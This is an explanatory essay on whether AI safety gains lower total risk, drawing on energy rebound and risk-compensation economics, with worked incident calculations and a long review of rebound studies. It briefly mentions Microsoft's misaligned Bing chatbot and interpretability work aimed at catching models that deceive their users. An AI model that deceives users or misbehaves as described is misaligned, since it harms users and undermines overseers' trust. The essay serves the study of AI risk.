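# Energy rebound, risk compensation and whether safer AI lowers total risk

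## How could a safety gain fail to lower total risk?

The rebound effect occurs when people use something more because it has become more efficient, so energy use falls less than expected. Risk compensation is a similar effect in which some people take more risk in an activity once it becomes safer, so accidents fall less than expected. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the energy effect in 1865, writing about coal. Risk compensation became well known through the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

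Cars can show both energy rebound and risk compensation. Someone who switches to a more fuel-efficient car pays less per kilometre, and may take a job further away or stop taking the train. Someone whose new car has better brakes and airbags may drive it faster on a wet road. The efficient car still burns less fuel on any given trip, and the safer car still protects its driver better at any given speed, but their owners may drive further or faster than before.

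Suppose an AI company finds a training method that halves how often its model does something seriously harmful, such as deleting a customer's files or helping an attacker write malicious code. This is a *safety gain*, a fall in the chance of harm at fixed capability and fixed use. The company may then sell the model to hospitals it had previously turned away, or release a stronger model it had kept back. Either step raises *exposure*, which means how widely people use a system and how capable it is. *Total risk*, the chance or expected amount of harm after people have adjusted their use, may end up lower than before, the same, or higher.

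Researchers recently began asking this question about AI. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, asked whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI systems. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, described ways that work on alignment (getting a system to act as its developer intends) could increase large-scale risk. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell analyzed the case of a developer with no rivals.

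Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical scenario in which researchers learn how to align many, though not all, AI systems with little loss of performance. They share the method with every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems on the market are just as risky as before, because companies used the added safety margin to release riskier systems and outcompete their rivals. The group, which built the web app with Trager, does not claim that this is the usual outcome. It treats seatbelts and bicycle helmets as cases where risk compensation reduces the benefit without eliminating it. It thinks a rise in total risk is highly unlikely in practice, because that result depends on restrictive assumptions in the model.

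### Measuring the offset

Economists express the rebound as a share of the saving that they expected:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ saving expected at unchanged use)

Suppose a driver covers 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres, or 1,200 litres a year. A car that burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres would cut this to 900 litres, an expected saving of 300. If cheaper driving leads him to drive 17,000 kilometres, he burns 1,020 litres and saves only 180. That is 60 per cent of the expected saving, so the rebound is 40 per cent.

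The same formula works for risk, with incidents in place of litres. Suppose an update to an AI model cuts serious incidents from 4 to 2 per million tasks, and customers were running 100 million tasks a year before the update. If use stays the same, incidents should fall from 400 to 200 a year. The actual number depends on how much more customers use the model once it is safer.

| Tasks after the update | Serious incidents | Actual saving | Rebound |
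|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 150 million | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 million | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| 250 million | 500 | −100 | 150% |

At 250 million tasks the update has *backfired*, the term for any rebound above 100 per cent. The model is twice as safe per task, but there are more incidents than before. The rebound can also be negative. If the company published a frank account of what the old model had been doing wrong, and alarmed customers cut back to 80 million tasks, incidents would drop to 160 and the reduction would be a fifth larger than expected.

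Total risk stays the same if use grows by the same factor by which the incident rate falls. If the rate falls from 4 to 0.4, use must grow tenfold to cancel the gain, but if it falls only to 3.6, growth of 11 per cent is enough. Small safety gains are therefore much easier to lose than large ones, at least when the response is extra use.

"Unchanged use" means use as it would have been without the update, which may be very different from last year's use because AI use grows for many reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose customers were going to reach 150 million tasks anyway. The old model would have caused 600 incidents and the updated one causes 300, so the full expected saving has been achieved and the rebound is zero. Comparing this year's 300 incidents with last year's 400 would wrongly suggest that half the benefit had been lost. If the update itself attracts another 30 million tasks,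 incidents rise to 360, the actual saving is 240 out of an expected 300, and the rebound is 20 per cent. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the update, so every measured rebound relies on an estimate of it.

Counting incidents works for harms that recur. A catastrophe that can happen only once calls for a probability. If each task carries a tiny, independent chance *h* of setting it off, the chance that *N* tasks all pass safely is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *N* times, which for small *h* is very nearly e^(−*hN*), where e is about 2.718. The product *hN* is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

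P = 1 − e^(−H)

With a chance of one in a billion per task and 100 million tasks, the cumulative hazard, *H*, is 0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent. Halving the chance per task lowers the probability to 4.9 per cent, and then doubling the number of tasks returns it to 9.5. Full rebound therefore occurs at the same number of tasks whether risk is measured as hazard or as probability. Partial rebound differs between the two measures, but only slightly when the hazard is small. At 150 million tasks, for example, it is 50 per cent in hazard and 51 per cent in probability. The gap is wide when the hazard is very large. If a safety gain cuts *H* from 4 to 2 and extra use raises it to 3, the rebound is 50 per cent in hazard, but the probability falls from 98.2 per cent to 86.5 and rises back to 95.0, a rebound of 73 per cent.

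Independence between failures is a strong assumption for software. If every copy of a model shares one hidden flaw, running more copies adds little to the chance that the flaw exists, and the probability of catastrophe may depend more on how capable the model is than on how many tasks it performs.

### More use, more dangerous systems, less care

The table covers only the simplest response to a safety gain, more use of the same system. A safety gain can also lead a developer to release a system that would otherwise not be used at all, and Guest and colleagues describe how this can go wrong even when the developer judges the risk correctly. A very badly aligned system would be so likely to cause a disaster that even a purely selfish developer would keep it off the market, so society is safe from it. A very well aligned system is released and is mostly harmless. A system in what they call the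 "dangerous valley" between these two is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it, but the developer would bear only part of the harm from an accident, and society would be better off if the system stayed in the laboratory. Safety work that moves a system into the valley but not past it raises total risk. (The rebound formula doesn't work in this case, because it divides by the expected saving, which is zero at zero use.) Regulators and the public can also help push a system into the valley if they drop their objections at the same intermediate point. The same problem can arise in deciding whether to start or continue training a model, because a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous before anyone releases it.

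A developer can also respond to a safety gain by deploying a more dangerous system, even if use does not increase. It may release a more capable successor, or connect the existing model to bank accounts and industrial controls that it previously kept out of reach. The model by Trager and colleagues centres on this response. In it, a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, and companies then pursue levels of performance that they would otherwise have thought too risky. In the running example, suppose customers still run 100 million tasks, but on a successor model that causes 3 incidents per million. That produces 300 incidents, a rebound of 50 per cent. This figure may understate the rebound in harm, because a more capable system can do more damage in each incident and the count does not measure severity.

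The third response, and the one most like that of the driver on the wet road, is to take less care. A programmer stops reading the code that an AI agent writes, a company shortens its testing, or a legislature postpones a rule. Some of this is sensible, since checking takes time and a system that errs half as often needs less of it, but some of it rests on a mistake. Guest and colleagues worry about a false sense of security, in which decision-makers believe a system is better aligned than it is, or infer from the good behaviour of today's systems that tomorrow's will behave as well. They even suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not fix its visibly misaligned Bing chatbot before release. Existing training methods could apparently have made the chatbot's faults less blatant, but would not necessarily have worked on more capable systems, and the episode alerted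 many people without doing much harm. We can only guess how much less cautious people would have been if the chatbot's faults had been less obvious.

The effects of these responses multiply. Growth in use to 150 million tasks would alone cause a rebound of 50 per cent, as would laxer checking that raised the incident rate from 2 to 3 per million. Together they would produce 450 incidents, compared with 400 before the update, which is a rebound of 125 per cent.

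Extra use increases the number of tasks, so a developer who tracks only the incident rate per task will miss it. Less care affects the rate itself, but its effect is hard to distinguish from that of an update that never worked as well as its makers hoped.

### Crowding out and new capabilities

Safety work can fail to lower total risk even if nobody takes more risk. Suppose a government pays for research that cuts the incident rate from 4 to 2 per million, but the developer had been about to do equivalent research itself and now moves its staff to something else. The rate would have fallen to 2 anyway, so the public money did not reduce risk. This is *crowding out*, in which one party does less safety work because another has done more. Under crowding out, some or all of the safety gain never occurs, whereas in risk compensation the gain occurs and people then offset it by taking more risk.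 Guest and colleagues raise the problem chiefly about alignment work that makes systems more useful, because developers have strong commercial reasons to do that work themselves. Trammell separated the two effects by considering a developer that does no safety work of its own, so that any offset had to come from its choice of capability and deployment.

Safety research can also produce new capabilities. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, may help catch a model that deceives its users, but it may also suggest better designs. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 project on models that can take in longer texts, which its researchers said was inspired by interpretability work. Capabilities gained this way are a by-product of the research and would exist even if nobody felt safer. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental insights matter much at the margin, given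 how many people already try to build more capable systems on purpose.

One technique can have both effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models more reliable. That may have made some developers comfortable releasing stronger ones, which would be risk compensation. The technique also made OpenAI's GPT-4 more useful, and so probably more profitable, and Guest and colleagues point out that the extra profit can pay for training the next generation. An outsider who saw only that more capable models followed would have trouble telling how much each effect contributed.

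Economists distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, which arises when someone else would bear the loss. A cyclist might leave a bicycle on a rough street because it is insured, which is moral hazard, or because its new lock is stronger, which is risk compensation.

In commentary on AI, "Jevons paradox" usually refers to cheaper computing. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token, the small unit of text that AI models process, had fallen more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025. According to the article, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, considered this an example of the paradox. The two figures cover different periods, so they cannot be used to calculate a rebound. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) similarly argues that models that reason at length give better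 answers the more computation they use, so demand has no natural ceiling and efficiency gains in energy use do not cap it. Both claims are about how much computing people buy. Cheaper tokens add to exposure, but they would do so even if no system had become safer, so a surge in use after a price cut is not evidence of risk compensation.

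## How can using energy more efficiently raise energy use?

The Jevons paradox takes its name from a chapter of *The Coal Question* (1865), in which Jevons asked how long Britain could rely on cheap coal. Many of his contemporaries expected better engines and furnaces to make up for a failing supply. There was plenty of room for improvement, since a good steam engine of the day did about a sixth of the work its coal could in theory do, and an open fireplace sent at least four-fifths of its heat up the chimney. But Jevons thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that burning coal more efficiently would mean burning less of it.

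Jevons limited this claim to industrial coal. Households burned about a third of the total, and he accepted that most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations. In industry, the coal burned equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If ironmasters find a way to make the same iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Jevons argued that the additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saves. He conceded that this might not always happen within a single industry, but he thought that growth in one industry stimulates most of the others, so coal use would rise anyway.

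Jevons's main example was the steam engine. In Thomas Savery's early engine the steam pressed directly on the water, without a piston, and lost so much heat that the engine was too expensive to run. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Thomas Newcomen added a piston, John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design, and James Watt's separate condenser improved it much further. By Jevons's figures, the old engines could raise 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, and the best engine of 1850 could raise 80 million, a fourteenfold gain. Meanwhile steam power spread from draining mines to supplying towns with water and driving factory machinery.

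Jevons's most striking figures come from Scotland, where ironmasters cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, yet total coal use in the trade rose tenfold. Iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. But these figures only compare before and after, and demand for iron was also growing for other reasons, such as railway building. An author Jevons quoted credited the main improvement, blowing preheated air into the furnace, with only "some part" of the trade's growth.

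Jevons concluded that better engines would hasten the end of Britain's cheap coal. In his preface, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" but warned that fuel might become expensive. He thought efficient machines would not protect British industry from higher prices, because foreign competitors could adopt them too. He still called the growth itself gratifying in the present.

### The channels

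Jevons's account combines several mechanisms that later economists separated. *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect* (Sorrell and Dimitropoulos, 2007), a study for the UK Energy Research Centre, describes them for both households and firms.

The *direct* effect is greater use of the service that has become cheaper. A household with a more efficient boiler pays less to heat a room, so it may keep the house warmer or heat rooms that it used to leave cold. It does this partly because heating is now cheaper relative to other things, and partly because the savings leave it slightly richer. A firm responds similarly, using cheaper power in place of labour or machinery and producing more.

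The *indirect* effect comes from energy used to provide other goods and services. The household may use the money it saved on gas for a holiday abroad, and the flight burns fuel. Making and installing the new boiler also took energy, which reduces the net energy saving.

Further effects work through the whole economy. If many households use less gas, its price falls and other people buy more of it. Goods that take a lot of energy to make fall in price more than other goods do, so consumers shift towards them. Cheaper steel makes cars cheaper, which increases demand for them. A more productive economy also grows faster and uses more energy as it grows. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos class all of these as indirect effects too, and call the sum of direct and indirect effects the *economy-wide rebound*. They expect the rebound to be larger for the whole economy than for one appliance, and larger over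 decades than over a year.

### When does the direct effect backfire?

The direct effect depends mainly on one number, the price elasticity of demand for the service. This is the percentage by which people increase their use of a service when its price falls by 1 per cent. It is usually written as a negative number, because use rises as price falls, but only its size matters here. Let *S* be the amount of the service, such as kilometres driven, and *ε* the efficiency, such as kilometres per litre. Energy use is

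E = S ÷ ε

and if a unit of energy costs *P*, a unit of the service costs *P* ÷ *ε*. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent and the price of energy stays constant. The service becomes about 1 per cent cheaper, so with an elasticity of *η* people use *η* per cent more of it. Energy use therefore changes by *η* − 1 per cent. It would have fallen by 1 per cent had people not responded, so the rebound is *η*. Energy use rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

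For larger improvements, if the elasticity *η* is constant, energy use is multiplied by *g*^(*η* − 1), where *g* is the factor by which efficiency rises. If the driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year on 1,200 litres gets a car that goes 25 per cent further on each litre, his fuel cost per kilometre falls by 20 per cent, because 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8.

| Elasticity | Distance (km) | Fuel (litres) | Change in fuel use | Rebound |
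|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 960 | −20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 15,685 | 1,004 | −16.3% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 16,771 | 1,073 | −10.6% | 47% |
| 1 | 18,750 | 1,200 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 19,606 | 1,255 | +4.6% | 123% |

The rebound in the second row is 18 per cent and not 20 because the simple rule is exact only for very small improvements.

Energy is often a small part of what a product costs, which makes backfire harder to reach. Suppose coal accounts for 40 per cent of the price of iron. If furnaces make 25 per cent more iron from each tonne of coal, iron becomes only 8 per cent cheaper. Buyers would then have to buy 25 per cent more iron for coal use just to stay level, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.7.

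The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose the expected cost of an AI system's mistakes makes up a tenth of what a hospital counts as the full cost of each task. Halving the rate of mistakes cuts the full cost by 5 per cent. To cancel the safety gain, the hospital would have to double its use of the system, which implies an elasticity of about 13.5. Extra use by existing customers is therefore unlikely to wipe out a safety gain, unless mistakes were a large part of the cost to begin with. Extra use is more likely to do so where fear of mistakes had kept the system out of use, as high coal consumption did with Savery's engine.

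### The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate

Economists returned to Jevons's question after the oil shocks of the 1970s. A 1978 US law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for household appliances, and forecasters assumed that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency would cut an appliance's energy demand by 1 per cent. Khazzoom (1980), in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, objected that this was too mechanical, because people run better appliances more, buy more of them, and use related equipment more. Khazzoom concluded that indiscriminate standards would backfire, but that selective standards combined with higher energy prices could work. Ruderman (1988), in *Do Appliance Efficiency Standards Really Save Energy?*, pointed out that Khazzoom's argument treats an efficient appliance as equivalent to cheaper energy and rests on a simple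 model of demand.

The equivalence no longer holds if the efficient appliance costs more to buy. Besen and Johnson (1981), in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, argued that a compulsory standard must raise the combined cost of buying and running an appliance. People would then want less of the service and use less energy for each unit of it, so energy use would have to fall. Besen and Johnson accepted that Khazzoom's result could still occur in some cases. Their argument is convincing if buyers were already choosing the appliance with the lowest combined cost. If buyers had been overlooking efficient models that would have saved them money, a standard could lower the combined cost, and Khazzoom's objection would still apply.

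Khazzoom was writing about particular appliances. Len Brookes, an economist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, made a broader claim about whole economies, and Sorrell and Dimitropoulos identified three arguments in his work:

- **Productivity.** Better forms of energy, above all electricity, make labour and capital more productive. Output then grows so fast that total energy use rises even as each unit of output needs less. Brookes relied here on historical research by Sam Schurr. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos objected that Schurr's evidence was mainly about the switch to better fuels, which is a different thing from getting more out of each unit of fuel.
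- **The missing comparison.** Analysts often estimate energy savings by asking how much today's economy would use at yesterday's efficiency. Brookes replied that without the efficiency gains today's economy would be smaller, so nobody should credit them with the whole difference. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos found this persuasive as rhetoric but short of evidence on how much growth was due to efficiency.
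- **Accommodation.** When energy prices jump, output falls. Efficiency gains help output to recover, so energy use ends up higher than if the economy had simply shrunk. Brookes's model for this ties output directly to useful energy and leaves out changes in labour, capital and most technology, which Sorrell and Dimitropoulos thought most economists would reject.

Brookes himself regarded the available evidence as only suggestive.

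Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, named the idea and expressed it mathematically. He defined the postulate as the claim that, at fixed real energy prices, gains in energy efficiency raise energy use above what it would otherwise have been. He called this a "disturbing assault on intuition and conventional wisdom" because, if it were true, conservation policies could make global warming worse. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos thought "Jevons-Brookes" would have been a more accurate name, because Khazzoom dealt only with the direct effect.

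### What Saunders proved

Saunders added energy to the standard model of long-run growth, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In the resulting model, an economy makes its output from capital, labour and energy, and invests part of that output as new capital. Technology improves at a constant rate and at no cost. Saunders set the rate at 1.2 per cent a year until 2100 and compared energy use with what it would be if technology did not improve.

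The result depends on the *production function*, the equation that relates inputs to output. One of the most common is the Cobb-Douglas function. With *K* for capital, *L* for labour and *τ* for the amount of work that each unit of energy does, it is

Y = K^a × L^b × (τE)^s, where a + b + s = 1

Firms buy energy until the last unit adds exactly as much to output as it costs. For this function, that occurs when

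P × E = s × Y

so spending on energy is always the same share, *s*, of output. If the price of energy is fixed, energy use must rise in step with output. Any improvement that increases output therefore increases energy use, including one that only makes workers more productive.

An improvement in energy efficiency alone can raise energy use only slightly. If energy takes 5 per cent of output and capital and labour are held constant, a 25 per cent improvement in *τ* raises energy use by about 1.2 per cent. This is still a rebound of about 106 per cent, because energy use would have fallen by 20 per cent if output and other inputs had not responded. Over time the economy also accumulates more capital, which adds to the increase.

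Saunders also tried a production function that lets economists choose how easily energy replaces other inputs, as measured by the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. If energy becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to other inputs, firms raise the ratio of energy to those inputs by *σ* per cent. When *σ* is 0, firms use inputs in fixed proportions, and when it is 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. In his 1992 simulations, efficiency improvements specific to energy raised energy use only if *σ* was above 1. He later derived a slightly lower threshold, 1 − *s*, for the short run, when capital and labour are constant.

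This condition is equivalent to the car driver's. With capital and labour constant, the price elasticity of demand for the work that energy does is *σ* ÷ (1 − *s*), which exceeds 1 exactly when *σ* exceeds 1 − *s*. If energy's share of output, *s*, is 5 per cent, the rebound from a small improvement in efficiency is about 53 per cent when *σ* is 0.5 and about 105 per cent when *σ* is 1.

Saunders proved that backfire follows from standard growth theory if energy easily replaces other inputs, but he did not prove that energy does so. He wrote that his analysis was "by no means proving the postulate" but made it much harder to dismiss, and he later said that growth theory does "not disallow" backfire. He also assumed that firms can move capital between uses for free, that everyone has a job, and that energy prices never change. In a real economy, a large rise in energy use would probably push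 up energy prices and so limit the rise.

### Is the answer built into the equation?

Critics can object that Saunders's choice of production function largely determined his conclusion. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that is sympathetic to him, reports that Saunders had expected efficiency to save energy and was surprised when energy use rose in his first model. It rose partly because firms in the model could replace other inputs with energy without limit, although nobody can make goods out of energy alone.

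Richard Howarth raised a related objection in 1997. Saunders had treated the work done by energy as if it came free with the fuel, but a warm room also requires a boiler and someone to install it. Howarth added a stage in which fuel, capital and labour combine in fixed proportions to produce this work. Fuel is only part of the cost of a warm room, and warm rooms are only part of what an economy produces, so cheaper heating has little effect on total demand, and backfire becomes unlikely. Saunders replied in *Does Predicted Rebound Depend on Distinguishing Between Energy and Energy Services?* (2000). He kept the extra stage but replaced its fixed proportions with a Cobb-Douglas function, and backfire returned. This showed that the extra stage was not what had removed backfire, which answered Howarth's specific point. It also strengthened the general objection, because each economist's result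 depended on the equation he had chosen. In *A View from the Macro Side*, published the same year, Saunders acknowledged that his broader claims were not empirical.

Sorrell and Dimitropoulos describe a 2007 paper in which Saunders worked out which production functions allow efficiency gains to save energy. Efficiency gains always save energy in functions with fixed proportions, but never in Cobb-Douglas functions. The function with an adjustable *σ* can give either result, but only if capital and labour are combined with each other before energy is added. If energy is combined first with either capital or labour, backfire always follows. Saunders admitted that relying on one particular ordering felt arbitrary. The translog, a more flexible function that many empirical researchers use, also always produced backfire once he imposed the usual condition that each additional unit of an input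 adds less than the one before.

This cast doubt on some of his own results. In 2005 he had built a calculator for the effects of new technologies and tested it on a hypothetical technology that made energy 20 per cent more productive and other inputs 5 per cent more productive. Across five US sectors, the energy improvement alone gave rebounds of 106 to 207 per cent, and both improvements together gave rebounds of 174 to 862 per cent. But the calculator used translog functions with that same condition imposed, so it was almost certain to show backfire.

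In 2008 Saunders recommended two less common functions that can represent any size of rebound. In 2013 he applied the approach to US industrial data for 1960 to 2005 and found a large rebound overall and backfire in six sectors. This was a better reply than his theoretical ones, because the data could have contradicted him. Economists also cannot look up the right value of *σ*, because Sorrell and Dimitropoulos found the published estimates of how easily energy replaces other inputs confusing and contradictory.

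Sorrell and Dimitropoulos concluded that no strong evidence supports the postulate as a general rule, but that rebounds across the whole economy are probably larger than most analysts assume. Energy's small share of costs is a reason to expect a small rebound only if an improvement saves nothing but energy. Many new technologies also save labour and capital, and so add far more to output than their fuel savings alone would. They therefore thought backfire more likely for technologies with many uses, such as steam engines and electric motors, especially when producers adopt them early in their development. They thought it less likely for technologies such as loft insulation, which has a single use in homes that already have heating. Jevons drew a similar distinction between furnaces and fireplaces.

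More reliable AI is probably more like the steam engine than loft insulation. Fewer mistakes mean less harm, but they also reduce the time people spend checking the work, which makes the system worth using for tasks that were previously too expensive to supervise.

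## How large has the energy rebound been when measured?

Estimates of the rebound range from almost nothing for washing machines in a small Kansas town to about 100 per cent for the whole US economy. Measurement gets harder as the scale grows, because researchers can watch what a household does with one new machine but have to estimate how much energy a country would have used without many efficiency improvements.

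Rebound is hard to measure even for a single machine, because people choose which one to buy. A family with four small children does more laundry than a retired couple, so it gains more from an efficient washer and is more likely to own one. Someone who compared the two homes might wrongly conclude that efficient washers make people wash more. The same problem arises with cars, because people with long commutes have good reason to buy fuel-efficient ones.

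### Washing machines in Kansas

Davis (2008), in *Durable goods and residential demand for energy and water*, avoided this problem by using records from a trial that gave every household the same washer. The US Department of Energy ran the trial in 1997 in Bern, a farming town of about 200 people, and the manufacturer Maytag sponsored it. For almost two months, households weighed each load of laundry and recorded how much water their old washers used. The organizers then replaced all the washers within a week, free of charge, and the households kept recording for another three months. Davis analyzed more than 18,000 loads from 95 households.

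The new washers used 48 per cent less energy per load, and households washed 5.6 per cent more laundry by weight. If energy use rises in proportion to weight, the rebound was about 6 per cent. This may be too high, because the new washers also had bigger drums. Households did no more loads than before but put more into each one, so some of the increase may have come from the bigger drums rather than lower running costs.

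After adjusting for the weather and the day of the week, Davis estimated that a 1 per cent fall in the running cost of a wash led people to wash 0.06 per cent more. When he instead compared households that still had their different old machines, the estimate was 0.23 per cent. The second estimate is imprecise, but it is too high, as one would expect if people who wash a lot buy efficient machines.

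The time laundry takes limited the response. Davis valued people's time at the average Kansas wage and found it made up 79 per cent of the full cost of a wash with the old machines and 92 per cent with the new ones, so spending less on energy and water made little difference to the total. The trial also supplied free detergent, which accounted for much of the fall in running costs. Davis expected an ordinary household that bought an efficient washer to do less than 3 per cent more washing.

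Nobody in the trial kept an old washer for comparison, so a seasonal change in laundry could have affected the result, although Davis got a similar estimate from July and August alone. The trial measured the direct effect well, but only for one appliance over a few months, and it did not track what people did with the money they saved.

Heating and cooling respond somewhat more than laundry. Davis cites a 1986 study by Dubin and colleagues of Florida homes that received free insulation and other improvements. The equivalent figures were 0.13 for air conditioning and 0.08 to 0.12 for electric heating.

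### Refrigerators and air conditioners in Mexico

Between 2009 and 2012 a national programme helped 1.9 million Mexican households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Each household had to give up an appliance at least ten years old, which the programme destroyed. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014), in *Cash for Coolers*, measured the effect using the electricity bills of all residential customers in the country. Replacing a refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 8 per cent, about a quarter of the saving that analysts had forecast, while replacing an air conditioner increased it.

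In an earlier version of the study, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2012) put the increase for air conditioners at 6 kilowatt hours a month on average, with almost no change in winter and more than 20 in summer. They thought refrigerators and air conditioners differed partly because of the alternatives available to households. People need to keep food cold even if their refrigerator is expensive to run, and they have little reason to keep it colder when running it gets cheaper. But they can use a fan instead of an expensive air conditioner, and may turn the air conditioner on more often once it costs less to run. Mexican electricity tariffs may have strengthened the response, because the price per unit rises with use and a household that saves power can drop into a cheaper band.

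A refrigerator that saves only a quarter of the forecast amount has not necessarily had a rebound of 75 per cent. Davis and colleagues did not think people were using their refrigerators more. They found that many households had bought larger models, or models with extra features such as ice dispensers in the door. Larger models count as rebound only if people chose them because efficient refrigerators are cheap to run, and some households may have wanted a bigger one anyway. Davis and colleagues also suspected that many of the old appliances worked badly or not at all. If so, the forecast savings were too high, because a broken refrigerator uses no electricity.

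This last point also affects the air conditioner result, because a household that replaces a broken air conditioner with a working one will use more power, however efficient the new one is. The increase in Mexico therefore combines a real rebound with the effect of repairing or replacing broken machines, and the electricity bills do not show how much each contributed. The increase is good evidence that the programme failed to save energy on air conditioning, but weaker evidence that efficiency alone caused a backfire.

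### Driving

Economists have studied driving more than any other use of energy, because many countries keep long records of traffic and fuel sales. They usually measure how much more people drive when the fuel cost per kilometre falls.

Small and Van Dender (2005), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, used data from US states for 1966 to 2001. They estimated distance driven, vehicle ownership and fuel efficiency together, because people who drive a lot may choose efficient cars. The rebound was 4.5 per cent in the short run (within a year) and 22.2 per cent in the long run, once people had fully adjusted to a lasting change.

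Drivers can take an extra weekend trip almost at once, but changing jobs or moving house takes longer. *The Rebound Effect for Automobile Travel* (Hymel and Small, 2014) cites research by Molloy and Shan showing that US house building continued to respond to a change in fuel prices for up to four years. A survey taken a few months after people buy an efficient car will miss any later moves further from work prompted by cheaper driving.

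The rebound also shrank over time. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, Small and Van Dender put it at 2.2 per cent in the short run and 10.7 per cent in the long run, about half the average for the whole period. As people earn more, they value their time more highly, so fuel becomes a smaller share of what a journey costs them in time and money. Cheap petrol in the late 1990s also reduced that share. Had petrol been at its average price for the whole period, the long-run rebound would have been 15.3 per cent.

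Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek (2018), in *The rebound effect in road transport*, combined 1,120 estimates from 74 studies. The average rebound was 10 to 12 per cent in the short run and 26 to 29 per cent in the long run. They found that it had declined over time and was larger where people were poorer, petrol was more expensive or the population was denser. At these averages, the driver whose new car should save him 300 litres a year would save about 265 litres at first and about 220 in the long run.

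Individual estimates vary far more than these averages suggest. Small and Van Dender mention two studies of US households from the 1990s, each using data from a single year, that estimated rebounds of 4 per cent and 87 per cent. Within a single year, fuel prices vary mainly between states, which also differ in traffic, population density and other things that affect how far people drive. Small and Van Dender therefore put more trust in studies that follow places or households over several years, and found that the long-run estimates from these studies clustered around 20 to 25 per cent.

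Later data partly reversed the decline. Hymel and Small extended the US series to 2009 and found that the rebound rose by about 2.5 percentage points in 2003 to 2009. Volatile fuel prices and heavy media coverage of them explained about half of the rise. Two studies of Californian cars, using odometer readings from smog tests, estimated the rebound at 14 to 26 per cent and 25 per cent over about two years. Hymel and Small considered the odometer readings unusually accurate, but warned that the second study relied on a spike in petrol prices during the recession of the late 2000s, when people who lost their jobs or homes may have driven less for reasons unrelated to petrol prices.

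Hymel and Small also found that drivers respond much more when fuel prices rise than when they fall. A more efficient car makes driving cheaper, so the response to falling prices is probably the better guide to rebound, and estimates based on price rises would be too high.

In US data for 1966 to 2007, David Greene found that people drove less when petrol became more expensive, but he found no direct effect of fuel efficiency on how far they drove. This casts doubt on a basic assumption of most studies, that a driver responds in the same way to a car that uses a fifth less fuel and to fuel that costs a fifth less. The assumption may well be wrong, because people see the price of petrol on a sign every week, whereas the fuel efficiency of their car changes only when they replace it. But the average efficiency of a country's cars changes slowly, which makes its effect hard to detect in national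 figures, so the effect could be zero or just too small for Greene to detect. He also found no firm evidence that drivers respond differently to price rises and price falls, contrary to Hymel and Small.

### Whole economies

None of these driving studies counts indirect effects. To include them, economists model an entire economy. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies that tried to do this.

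In 21 of the studies, researchers used a *computable general equilibrium* model, a set of equations for how firms, households and trading partners respond to one another's prices. They start from the accounts of a real economy, run the model with and without an efficiency improvement, such as 5 per cent better energy efficiency in every industry, and compare the energy use. The average rebound was 58 per cent and the median 55 per cent. Improvements in homes and in industry gave rebounds of similar size.

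The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In one model of Spain the rebound was 87 per cent, but it ranged from 15 to 230 per cent when the researchers varied their assumptions. In a model of the UK, the rebound for electricity was 21 per cent if the supply of labour was fixed and 47 per cent if people worked more when wages rose. Brockway and colleagues found the results especially sensitive to how easily firms can replace other inputs with energy, which also determined Saunders's theoretical results. The values modellers choose for this are only loosely related to the published estimates.

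One study of Scotland found a rebound above 130 per cent, while a similar study of the whole UK found about 30 per cent. Researchers assumed a 5 per cent improvement in energy efficiency across all production in both studies. The difference came mostly from trade, because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales and sells more when its power is cheaper. Some of the extra Scottish generation presumably replaced generation in England, in which case the rebound for Britain as a whole would be smaller than for Scotland.

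Counting energy use across more of the economy can reduce the measured rebound as well as increase it. Koesler and colleagues, for example, modelled an increase in the energy efficiency of German industry and found a smaller rebound for the world than for Germany alone. In the model, German firms won orders from competitors abroad, which then used less energy.

The other 12 studies used various methods, and their average rebound was 71 per cent. That average depends on a questionable choice about a study of 55 countries by Adetutu and colleagues, which estimated a rebound of 90 per cent in the short run and minus 36 per cent in the long run. The review's average matches its table only if it includes the short-run figure. With the long-run figure, it would be about 60 per cent. Brockway and colleagues found the negative result hard to interpret and noted that it contradicts all the other research,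 which is a good reason to distrust the whole study, including its short-run figure.

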